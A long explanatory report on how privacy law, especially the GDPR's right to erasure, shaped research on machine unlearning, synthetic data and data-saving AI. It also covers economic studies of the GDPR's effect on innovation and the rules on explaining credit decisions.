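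The GDPR exempts anonymous data, which gives companies a similar reason to share synthetic customer records. So far, the exemption has more clearly encouraged the use of synthetic data than improved privacy protection, because many vendors rely on distance tests.

None of this applies to the K2 Team's maths problems, which the team would have had the same reasons to generate without any privacy law. A count of papers, products or patents labelled "synthetic data" would still include them, so treating the total as a response to privacy law would credit the law with work that came from a shortage of text. Machine learning research has also influenced privacy methods. Sarmin and colleagues attribute the renewed interest in synthetic data to advances in generative neural networks and language models, and Apple's system depends on a language model that can write a plausible email.

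## Machine unlearning, removing data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) explains that deleting a record from the training set leaves the model's parameters unchanged until someone retrains it, and that those parameters can sometimes reproduce the original data. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reproduced accurate addresses and phone numbers from its training text.

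The surest way to remove data from a trained model is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. For VaultGemma, this would mean repeating 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips whenever someone requested a deletion. Researchers who study unlearning look for ways to get the same result with less computation.

### The right to erasure

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In the Google Spain case of 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can make a search engine remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The newspaper could keep the notices online. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and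 colleagues, 2024), the court ruled in 2019 that Google had to remove such links only from its European versions, and did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

The "right to be forgotten" therefore began as a right to have information hidden from people who search for a name. Article 17 of the GDPR goes further and lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, sets out the conditions in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds, such as that they have withdrawn consent or that the organisation used the data unlawfully. The organisation can refuse under five exceptions, including those for freedom of expression and some research.

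European data protection authorities have issued more than 500 final decisions on erasure in cross-border cases, more than on any other subject. In 2025, 32 authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations responded. The EDPB lists seven recurring problems, including missing procedures, untrained staff and data left in backups, but trained AI models are not among them. Some organisations had anonymised the data badly instead of deleting it.

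### When a model contains personal data

Article 17 applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) about this in September 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the model holds no records that anyone could look up. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining that data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. Both conditions cover any means of getting the data that someone is reasonably likely to use.

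National authorities decide case by case, and they need more than the developer's claim. A model that only a company's employees can reach may pass more easily than one open to the public. Some models cannot pass, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings.

This is a performance standard, because the developer chooses how to meet it. The EDPB mentions removing personal data before training, differential privacy and testing against attacks. If the developer succeeds, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. The opinion thus gives developers a stronger reason to stop models memorising personal data than to learn how to remove it afterwards.

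### Whether any authority has required unlearning

In the orders and guidance described here, no US, EU or UK authority has required machine unlearning. The US has ordered a company to delete whole models, while EU and UK authorities have treated unlearning as optional or unproven.

The American order concerned Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had switched on facial recognition for most users without asking, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition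 settlement* reports. A penalty like this gives a company good reason to ask for consent but little reason to study unlearning, because Everalbum would have had to give up the models even if it could have removed the disputed photos' influence.

European authorities have more options. According to the EDPB, they can order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it used unlawfully. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. A developer that can remove data precisely might therefore keep a model that it would otherwise lose. But authorities may also consider whether a measure is technically and financially feasible, so a developer that cannot remove data might avoid the order. The Clean Air Act was much stricter, since carmakers that could show they lacked the technology got only a one-year suspension of the emissions standards.

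The opinion mentions unlearning by name only as a voluntary measure. Developers can let people report that a model has reproduced their data, then try "relevant unlearning techniques".

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been more sceptical. According to Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025), it thought nobody had yet shown unlearning to be feasible in practice. In the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, a response to the same consultation, developers called retraining impractical and preferred output filters, which check a model's answers before users see them. The campaign group Privacy International argues instead, in *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, that if a technology cannot uphold people's rights, regulators should not permit it for the sake of innovation.

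The ICO announced in October 2026 that ten leading developers had changed their practices or promised to. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are changes to documents. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users, and Apple promised to add detail to its privacy documentation. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, says the companies also committed to better ways for people to exercise their rights. Heaton adds that the regulator accepts that removing a person's data from a trained model is still an open problem. The ICO says it is raising the "boundaries of the law" with the government, which could lead ministers to adapt the law to the technology.

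The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on collecting training data from the web also draw on the law on search engines. Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that a developer that collects sensitive data by accident may fall outside the GDPR's usual prohibition on using it. Among other conditions, the developer's work must resemble a search engine's, and the developer must take steps to stop the data from spreading. These steps are closer to hiding a search result than to unlearning.

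### Exact and approximate unlearning

Computer scientists needed a more precise definition than the law provides. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) gives the one that Antonio Ginart and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. A deletion procedure is exact if, for every dataset D and every record i,

delete(D, learn(D), i) has the same probability distribution as learn(D₋ᵢ)

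- learn is the training procedure, which turns a dataset into a model.
- D₋ᵢ is the dataset without record i.
- delete takes the dataset, the trained model and the record to remove, and produces a new model.

The definition compares probabilities because training is partly random. The parameters usually start at random values and the examples are processed in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Exact unlearning must be as likely as retraining to produce any particular model, but the two need not produce the same model in a given run. The definition is hard to enforce because a regulator cannot test it by examining one finished model, and would have to check the deletion procedure and the developer's records instead.

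Approximate unlearning allows the distribution of unlearned models to differ slightly from that of retrained models. Researchers often limit the difference with the ε and δ of differential privacy. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. Bogen and colleagues point out that the proofs rely on assumptions that real systems do not always meet. Nearly all of these methods were also designed for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and they do not transfer easily to models that write text.

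### From sums to shards

*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits a 2015 work by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang with introducing the concept. Their method gives the learning algorithm only totals computed from the training data, which makes a single record easy to remove. Suppose 60 of the 200 spam messages used to train a spam filter contain the word "prize", a rate of 30 per cent. To remove one of those 60 messages, the program subtracts 1 from each total and gets 59 out of 199, or 29.6 per cent. Training without that message would have given exactly the same rate.

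In a neural network, each training update starts from the parameters that the previous updates produced, so removing an early example would change every later step.

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) studies data deletion in k-means clustering. This method sorts records into k groups, places a centre at the average of each group, reassigns every record to its nearest centre, and repeats the last two steps. Removing a record shifts an average slightly, and the shift can affect all later rounds.

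One of the two solutions rounds the centres to a coarse grid. If a group of 1,000 records has an average of 5.1, deleting a record with the value 9 lowers the average to about 5.096. Rounded to the nearest half, both averages are 5, so the later rounds of training would have been the same. The program retrains only when a deletion would have changed a rounded centre. Across six datasets, the two solutions made deletion more than 100 times as efficient on average and produced groups of similar quality.

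Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method for neural networks in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, and it works like this:

1. Split the data into parts called shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
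4. To make a prediction, combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete a record, go back to the copy saved before its slice, and retrain that one model from there without the record.

With ten shards of equal size, one deletion requires retraining on at most a tenth of the data, but several deletions soon spread across the shards. The chance that a given shard is unaffected by ten random deletions is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so ten deletions affect about 65 per cent of the shards on average. Fifty would affect more than 99 per cent. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this spread as one of SISA's main limitations.

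Using more shards reduces retraining but can lower accuracy. With 100 shards, ten deletions affect fewer than 10 per cent of them, but each model learns from only 1 per cent of the data. *Machine Unlearning* found that accuracy barely fell on simple tasks. On complex ones, SISA needs to be combined with other techniques, such as starting from a model already trained on other data.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. By the formula above, eight random deletions would affect about 34 per cent of the 20 shards, so sharding alone would make retraining about three times as fast, and slicing would account for the rest of the speed-up on the shopping records.

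Developers must use SISA from the start of training, so it cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Bogen and colleagues consider such methods too expensive for today's largest generative models.

### Facts, characters and hazardous knowledge

With language models, people began asking for the removal of behaviors and knowledge as well as individual records. A novelist may want a model to stop reproducing a book, and a government may want it to lack knowledge useful for making weapons. Thousands of documents may each contribute a little to such knowledge, so there is no single record to delete. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore adjust the trained model to make certain outputs less likely. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression rather than removal, and think it resembles alignment techniques more than unlearning.

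Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped the early research. For one of them, TOFU, Pratyush Maini and colleagues created 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Because the authors did not exist, a model could learn about them only from this material. The team trained one model on all the authors and another on all but a few, then tried to make the first model match the second. This applied the older definition of unlearning, which uses a retrained model as the standard, on a small scale. None of the methods they tested worked well by that standard.

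The other benchmark, WMDP, tests for hazardous knowledge. Nathaniel Li and colleagues wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, choosing topics close to dangerous knowledge without including the most sensitive details. They also developed a suppression method that cut one model's score on the biology questions from about 64 per cent to 31 per cent, when guessing would give 25 per cent, and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by only one percentage point. WMDP has no retrained model to compare with, so a low score could mean either that the model no longer has the knowledge or that it no longer expresses it.

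Later research cast doubt on such scores. In a paper presented in 2025, Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues called unlearning benchmarks "weak measures of progress", partly because some methods had damaged other knowledge more than the benchmarks showed. The same year, Vineeth Dorna and colleagues combined TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark in a framework called OpenUnlearning, which tests the evaluation measures as well as the unlearning methods. Researchers have often recovered knowledge that a method seemed to have removed.

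### Filtering before training

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data from which an automated filter had removed text related to biological threats. The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

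The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but about as well as the other models on unrelated subjects. They were also more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

Filtering is the same as retraining without the data, except that it happens before the first training run, when it requires little extra computation. It suits hazards that a developer can foresee, but it is less useful for someone who withdraws consent after the model is finished, the case that Article 17 covers. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use hazardous information when a user supplied it.

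### What unlearning can do for policy

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers expect too much of unlearning because they confuse removing data from a model with suppressing its outputs. Removing data does not guarantee that the model will stop producing related information. A model retrained without one patient's records may still guess that patient's illness from what it learned about similar people. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of him under open licences.

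Suppression has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the information in the system. For example, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise him.

It is also hard to decide what to remove. If someone asks a developer to delete pictures of them, the developer has to decide whether that includes family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. Hazardous knowledge may consist of facts that are each harmless in isolation. Someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high school chemistry, but a model without high school chemistry would be much less useful. Even a perfect method could not control what people do with harmless answers. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon, and advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts.

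*Deep Ignorance* answers part of this argument. The filter's boundary was imperfect, but it kept out most of the hazardous knowledge that the tests measured and did not noticeably harm the model's other capabilities. However, the tests relied largely on multiple-choice questions, and Bogen and colleagues object that these do not capture open-ended reasoning.

Another answer is that some legal claims require only that the data be removed. If a person complains that a company used their data without consent, retraining the model without it resolves the complaint, even if the model can still make guesses about them. Bogen and colleagues accept this. Their criticism is therefore strongest where the goal is to control what a model can say or help with, as with hazardous knowledge.

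Privacy International's position raises a harder objection to the advice that regulators ask only for reasonable efforts. Under that standard, a developer that builds a model from which nobody can remove data faces a lighter duty than one that plans for deletion from the start. SISA shows that planning for deletion is possible, at least for smaller models. A regulator that wanted to encourage such planning could judge a developer's efforts from the model's design onward.

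### How a legal right became a research question

The legal motive is easier to see here than for differential privacy or federated learning, because the researchers state it themselves. Ginart and colleagues cite the EU's right to be forgotten in the first sentence of their abstract. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that, on simple tasks, SISA could handle far more requests than Google expected under the GDPR. *Graph Unlearning* (2021), which adapts the idea to networks of connected records, is also motivated by the legislation.

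Machine unlearning also has origins and uses outside privacy law. Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio described a way to remove examples from one type of model in 2001, long before Google Spain. Cao and Yang's method also protects against attackers who slip false data into a training set, as *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (2021) notes, so developers would have had some use for it without any privacy law. But a developer that discovers false data can often wait for the next scheduled retraining. When thousands of people have a right to deletion that they can exercise at any time, the amount of computation each deletion takes matters much more, and Ginart, Bourtoule and their colleagues set out to reduce it.

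Researchers also worked on a stricter problem than the law clearly required them to solve. They commonly read Article 17, the GDPR's right to erasure, as covering trained models as well as data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still open to debate. The right therefore influenced the invention and improvement of unlearning methods before any authority had decided what it required of a model. It has had much less effect on their adoption, since developers can offer regulators output filters instead.

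AI safety researchers then took up unlearning from privacy research. In 2024 an international scientific report on AI safety, prepared for a summit in Seoul, suggested that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". The term and the goal transferred more easily than the methods, because SISA deletes known records, while hazardous knowledge is spread across many records. Policy also influenced the safety research. Li and colleagues begin the abstract of their WMDP paper with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which warned that models could help people make weapons. The order did not require developers to remove such knowledge from their models.

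## What patents and firm data show about privacy law

The history of a technique can show why its inventors built it, but not whether a law changed the amount or kind of research across a whole industry. Economists have studied that question using patents, surveys and company accounts, mostly after the GDPR. They have found some evidence that the law redirected invention, but very little that it increased the total amount of it.

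### Estimating what would have happened without the law

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose European firms filed 100 AI patents a year before the GDPR and 130 a year afterwards, while American firms went from 200 to 280. European filings grew by 30 per cent and American filings by 40 per cent, so the estimated effect of the GDPR is −10 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if European filings would have grown as fast as American ones without the law. Researchers can check whether filings in the two groups grew at the same rate before the law, but they cannot observe how European filings would have changed afterwards without it.

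Researchers studying the GDPR lack a clean comparison group, because the law applies to any company that targets people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so many American firms had to comply too. In *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) doubt that any firm in Germany was unaffected. The EU also adopted the law two years before applying it, so firms could adapt early.

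Enforcement has also been uneven. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026), a review of the empirical research, suggests that regulators let websites exploit grey areas in the consent rules. On European news sites, the average number of third-party cookies (small files that outside companies use to track visitors) fell from about 87 to 32 when the GDPR took effect, then rose to 58. National rules differ too. Researchers in Finland found that the GDPR did not reduce the number of studies using medical registries, but a 2020 Finnish law did.

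One study compared the European and American customers of a cloud computing provider and found that by 2020 the Europeans were storing 26 per cent less data, relative to earlier trends. Martin and von Grafenstein do not accept this as an effect of the GDPR. The largest drop was among manufacturers, which are unlikely to use more personal data than software companies. The AI boom also began at about the same time as the GDPR. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, which could explain much of the gap.

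Martin and von Grafenstein find similar faults in other studies. In a widely cited study, Janssen and colleagues blamed the GDPR when a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, but Google was deliberately removing low-quality apps around that time, and Apple's store had no comparable losses. Another study attributed the movement of clinical trials out of Europe to the GDPR without accounting for the Covid-19 pandemic.

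### AI that needs less data

The most direct test of whether the GDPR changed the direction of AI research comes from Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*. They examined patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021, and sorted AI methods by how much data they need. As Martin and von Grafenstein describe the categories, the data-intensive one is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The data-saving one includes:

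- rules-based systems, which follow instructions that people have written
- Bayesian methods, which start from explicit assumptions and adjust them as evidence arrives
- transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another
- synthetic data.

AI patenting overall moved towards data-intensive methods during the 2010s. Frey and colleagues compared applicants that were more and less exposed to EU markets, and found that the GDPR led the more exposed ones to file more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones than before. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the change.

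The effects were small. Martin and von Grafenstein report that EU companies' data-saving patents rose by 1.6 per cent, their data-intensive patents fell by 1.5 per cent, and their AI patenting overall fell by 1.1 per cent. *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes the researchers who produced the estimates, and they give the first two figures in percentage points. If data-saving methods made up 20 per cent of a company's AI patents, a rise of 1.6 per cent would bring that share to 20.3 per cent, while a rise of 1.6 percentage points would bring it to 21.6 per cent. Percentage points are more likely to be right, because Martin and von Grafenstein also write "per cent" when reporting another study's percentage points. On either reading, American companies kept a wide lead in data-saving patents.

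Of the four techniques covered in earlier sections, only synthetic data appears in the data-saving category, and companies often generate it because they are short of text or images. Federated learning and differential privacy make it easier to use data that a developer could not otherwise collect or publish, but they do not reduce the amount of data a model needs, and differential privacy usually requires more for the same accuracy. Developers also use both to train neural networks, so a patent on either could count as data-intensive. A company that responded to the GDPR by inventing a better form of federated learning might therefore add to the data-intensive category, which the law is supposed to have shrunk.

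Rules-based systems are decades older than the GDPR, so some of the shift may be a return to earlier methods. The study by Frey and colleagues is good evidence that a privacy law can move research away from methods that need large datasets, but weak evidence about techniques that protect the people in those datasets.

Other studies of AI patents have had mixed results. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) found less AI patenting in countries under the GDPR than in other countries after the EU announced the law. The difference was larger in countries whose cultures are more averse to uncertainty, where the researchers expected inventors to worry more about bureaucracy. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with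 Canada and Israel, and found no significant change in the amount of AI patenting or in the share of data-saving methods. However, it covered so few countries that it could easily have missed an effect of one or two per cent.

### Patents on privacy technology

In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) looked for a response to the GDPR in the fields most closely related to it. They followed 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They treated an industry in a given country as more exposed if a larger share of its sales to consumers went to people in the EU. They excluded EU firms to avoid mistaking other changes in the European economy for effects of the GDPR.

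Firms more exposed to the GDPR began patenting faster in fields related to it. Exposed technology companies also lost 2.1 per cent of their profits, though the loss tapered off after a year. Their sales did not fall, which suggests that the loss came from the cost of complying. Exposed industries may have differed in ways that Frey and Presidente could not measure, so they do not claim that the GDPR caused these changes.

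Martin and von Grafenstein report that the total number of new patents did not change. If so, firms shifted effort from other work to compliance. Research on pollution rules suggested a similar shift.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared the EU with the United States directly. They counted applications to the European Patent Office in computer security and cryptography, and measured growth between 2015–17 and 2019–22:

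| Applications counted | Growth in the EU | Growth in the US |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Only those they class as high quality | 70.9% | 44.2% |

Tomić and Dragičević give more weight to the second row and conclude that the GDPR may have discouraged low-value filings while good ones increased. But they count an application as high quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors come from at least three countries. A team from California, Texas and New York would fail this test even if its work were as good as that of a team from France, Belgium and Germany, which would pass. If European researchers began working across borders more often, the figures would rise in the same way.

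They also compared the EU with a weighted mix of 70 per cent United States and 30 per cent Japan, which best matched the EU's record before 2018. Afterwards, privacy technology's share was 4.6 percentage points lower in the EU than in this mix. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the comparison for 11 other countries, treating each as if it had been the one affected. The EU's result ranked third out of 12, so it could easily be due to chance.

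The number of these patents followed the growing number of EU policy documents on privacy more closely than it followed the date the GDPR took effect. Firms may have acted on early signs of the law, as Engelhard did with car exhaust. If so, the years before the GDPR already include some of its effect, and a before-and-after comparison understates it. But the growth of online business could also explain both trends. The two patent codes are too broad to rule this out, since companies need computer security to keep out criminals whatever privacy law requires.

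### What patent counts miss

Patent counts include only inventions that someone tried to patent. The researchers who introduced differential privacy, federated averaging and SISA published their methods in papers, and a count would include that work only if the researchers or their employers also filed for patents. Patent counts also don't measure adoption. Google's release of more than 30 privately trained keyboard models was a major use of existing techniques, but it may not have produced any new patents.

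A minor variation also adds as much to a patent count as a major advance. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) reports that China has the most AI patents, but American patents are the most influential, measured by citations from later patents. *The Technological Paradigm, Stupid* (Presidente, 2025) similarly notes that Chinese companies and universities lead in the number of deep learning patent applications, but not necessarily in their value. So neither China's lead nor a small rise in European data-saving patents is good evidence of better technology.

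### Products, projects and the use of AI

Sales of new products avoid some of these problems, because customers have to find an invention worth buying. Blind and colleagues used data from the German innovation survey from 2011 to 2020. Nearly every firm had to comply with the GDPR, so they compared firms whose managers said data protection rules had affected the firm's innovation, for better or worse, with similar firms whose managers said they had not.

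Total innovation output did not change significantly, but the type of innovation did. The share of sales from products new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from products new to the market fell by 0.9 points. Small and young firms, service firms and firms that sell to other businesses accounted for most of the change.

Blind and colleagues think the GDPR made firms reorganise their data, which showed them ways to improve existing products but left them fewer resources for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms altered products to comply with the law and then counted the alterations as innovations. They point out that firms which said the GDPR had hampered innovation also sold more of these improved products, so those firms apparently did not value the improvements much. The study did not directly measure why firms changed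 their products, so it cannot show which explanation is right. It also relies on managers to report whether the law affected their firms, and managers whose new products failed may be more inclined to blame the law.

The GDPR looks much more harmful in surveys than in the sales figures. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asks companies whether the GDPR caused an innovation project to fail, or stopped them attempting one, in the previous year. In 2019, 14 per cent said yes. In every survey since 2020, between 56 and 100 per cent have. It is hard to believe that every German company lost a project to one law in a single year, so the question's wording or the choice of respondents probably inflated the highest figures.

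ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, reported milder results. In 2019, 35 per cent of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, 40 per cent said it had made no difference, and fewer than 5 per cent said it had helped. ZEW also found that the share of firms in Germany's information economy that said the law hindered or prevented their use of AI rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 24 per cent in 2024. Companies may exaggerate the harm from a law that costs them money, but two separate organisations found that far more firms reported harm than help.

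In medicine, most of the evidence consists of individual cases. One Nordic research group reported spending more time complying with the GDPR than doing research. Firmer evidence comes from the United States, where studies found that state privacy laws slowed hospitals' adoption of technologies that depend on patient data. A privacy law can therefore delay the use of one technology while encouraging another.

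The best evidence that the GDPR encouraged AI comes from Cao and Kretschmer's 2025 study of large US financial companies, which Martin and von Grafenstein describe. Five years after the law took effect, companies with a larger share of the European market were investing more in machine learning and had introduced more AI projects that raised revenue. Cao and Kretschmer argue that AI and the GDPR both require a company to know what data it holds and to keep it in consistent formats, and that the law forced managers to do this expensive work, which they tend to put off.

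This is close to Porter and van der Linde's argument that managers overlook profitable improvements until a rule makes them look for them. But the sample contained only 11 companies, so one or two could have produced the result. A bank with a large European business may also differ from its rivals in other ways that make it invest in AI. Martin and von Grafenstein add that these companies could reorganise their data because of European law and then use it under looser American rules, an advantage few European companies have.

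### Large firms and small ones

Complying with a privacy law has fixed costs, such as legal advice and new software, which a large company can spread over more sales. Large companies also have existing customers who can give consent. In one case that Martin and von Grafenstein cite, a well-known company asked its customers to renew their consent, and 72 per cent agreed to some data collection but only about 4 per cent to sharing data with third parties. New companies often depend on data from third parties because they have few customers of their own.

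Evidence from California is consistent with this. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, gives people more control over the sale of their data. Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet studied its effects on companies that sell voice-controlled AI products, using customer satisfaction and financial results instead of patents. After the law passed, firms with large stores of their own data gained more satisfied customers, performed better financially and invested more than firms without them. The law made data harder to buy, which gave an advantage to firms that already had it.

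Small firms fared worse than large ones in Europe too. Frey and Presidente found that smaller companies bore most of the GDPR's costs, and Frey and colleagues found that the law strengthened established companies' dominance of AI patenting. Several studies estimate that the monthly number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 22 to 25 per cent relative to earlier trends and to the United States, mainly because American investors made fewer deals there. Young firms that relied on data lost the most. The AI boom could also explain part of this gap, since it gave investors more opportunities in America.

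These results complicate Lev-Aretz and Strandburg's argument that a privacy rule could correct a market in which large stores of personal data are too profitable. Restricting trade in data can make an existing store more valuable by making it harder for a newcomer to build another.

### The industry that the GDPR created

The clearest new business to come from the GDPR is compliance software. These products record people's consent, track where a company keeps personal data, handle requests for access or deletion, and produce the documents that regulators ask for. Martin and von Grafenstein trace the industry directly to the law and report that several companies in it have been valued at over $1 billion.

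Most of the successful companies are American. The GDPR created demand in North America because firms there had to comply to serve European customers. European start-ups found it harder to grow because they had a fragmented home market, less demand and less venture capital. A rule can thus encourage innovation that happens mostly outside the region that adopted it.

Techniques that let companies analyse data without exposing it have sold less well. Martin and von Grafenstein report that differential privacy, trusted execution environments and several cryptographic methods have struggled commercially, while synthetic data has not. Sales figures leave out companies such as Google that build these techniques for their own products. The exception for synthetic data is not encouraging, because many vendors test its privacy only weakly.

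The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, which gives them a reason to buy record-keeping software. Some of the result is compliance only on paper, but the software can also change how a company handles data, as Cao and Kretschmer assume in their explanation. The law rarely makes a company adopt a technique such as differential privacy, and most buyers have chosen products that meet the duties they certainly have.

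### The balance of the evidence

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most, but concluded that the GDPR has had a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe. The evidence that the effect is negative is stronger than the evidence that it is large. Most of the measured effects are small and come from data that ends around 2021, while the most alarming figures come from surveys. Martin and von Grafenstein argue that the harm may build up over time, which is possible but has not yet been measured. Frey and Presidente note that their figures don't include any benefit to people whose data the law protects.

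Tomić and Dragičević reach a more favourable conclusion, partly because EU patenting in privacy technology never fell in absolute terms. But patenting can keep rising even while a law holds it back, as the example of European and American filings shows. Tomić and Dragičević also attribute only about 2 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation. That estimate uses an index of product market regulation, so it does not measure the effect of privacy law.

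The weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, has reasonable support. After the GDPR, companies filed more patents in related fields, EU firms moved slightly towards AI that needs less data, and entrepreneurs built a compliance software industry. The studies that also measured total innovation found no increase, which suggests that the regulation redirected innovation rather than adding to it.

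The GDPR lets companies largely choose how to comply, as the narrow form of the hypothesis recommends, but Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that in practice its principles "delivered paralysis more than flexibility". Economists at one European public institution had to limit their collection of prices from websites because they might accidentally pick up personal data in product reviews. Martin would therefore loosen the restrictions on using data, while von Grafenstein thinks they already permit most research and would make the law clearer. But the GDPR is a poor test of the narrow form because few of its duties define an outcome as precisely as a limit on car exhaust does.

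The strong form, in which a rule raises profits as well as innovation, has almost no support here. Exposed technology companies lost profits, at least for a time, and German firms sold fewer products that were new to the market. The main evidence for the strong form is the study of 11 American financial companies.

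## Explanation and certification rules before frontier AI

Privacy laws mostly restrict what developers may do with data, while long-standing rules for lenders and aircraft makers constrain the decision or the machine itself. A lender that refuses someone credit has to give reasons, and an aircraft maker has to show that a system is safe before it enters service. People now ask similar things of AI developers, who might have to explain a model's outputs or prove that it will not do certain things. The lending and aviation duties now apply to machine learning too, and have encouraged different kinds of research.

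### Reasons for a refused loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send an adverse action notice, which states the reasons for refusal, to the people they turn down. CUInsight's *Fair lending obligations and decision-making algorithms* quotes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act, which requires the reasons to be "specific" and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.

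A simple scoring model makes this duty easy to meet. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 500 on this illustrative formula:

score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands of dollars + 10 × years in current job − 40 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of $40,000, two years in the job and one missed payment scores 300 + 160 + 20 − 40 = 440. The official commentary on Regulation B lets the lender compare the applicant, factor by factor, with applicants who barely passed. If they average $47,000, three years and 0.45 missed payments, the applicant is 28 points behind them on income, 22 on missed payments and 10 on time in the job. The lender would give income and the missed payment as the main reasons in the notice.

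A neural network has no such list of points. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) confirmed that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. On that reading, a lender that cannot identify the reasons cannot lawfully use the model to refuse applicants. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, according to an updated entry in the National Consumer Law Center's library, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, but it may lead lenders to expect less enforcement.

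### The right to explanation

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, such as a refusal of credit. Article 22 lets the person ask for human involvement and contest the decision, and Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, part of the law's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself.

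In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". They expected it to burden industry but saw an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that people could explain. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. The law mentioned explanation in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not bind anyone by itself, and the legislators had left it out of the safeguards in Article 22. They read Article 15 as requiring only a general description of the system, which a company could write before it had made any decisions. The difference matters for research because a company can give every customer the same general description, but explaining each decision requires a way to get reasons from the model.

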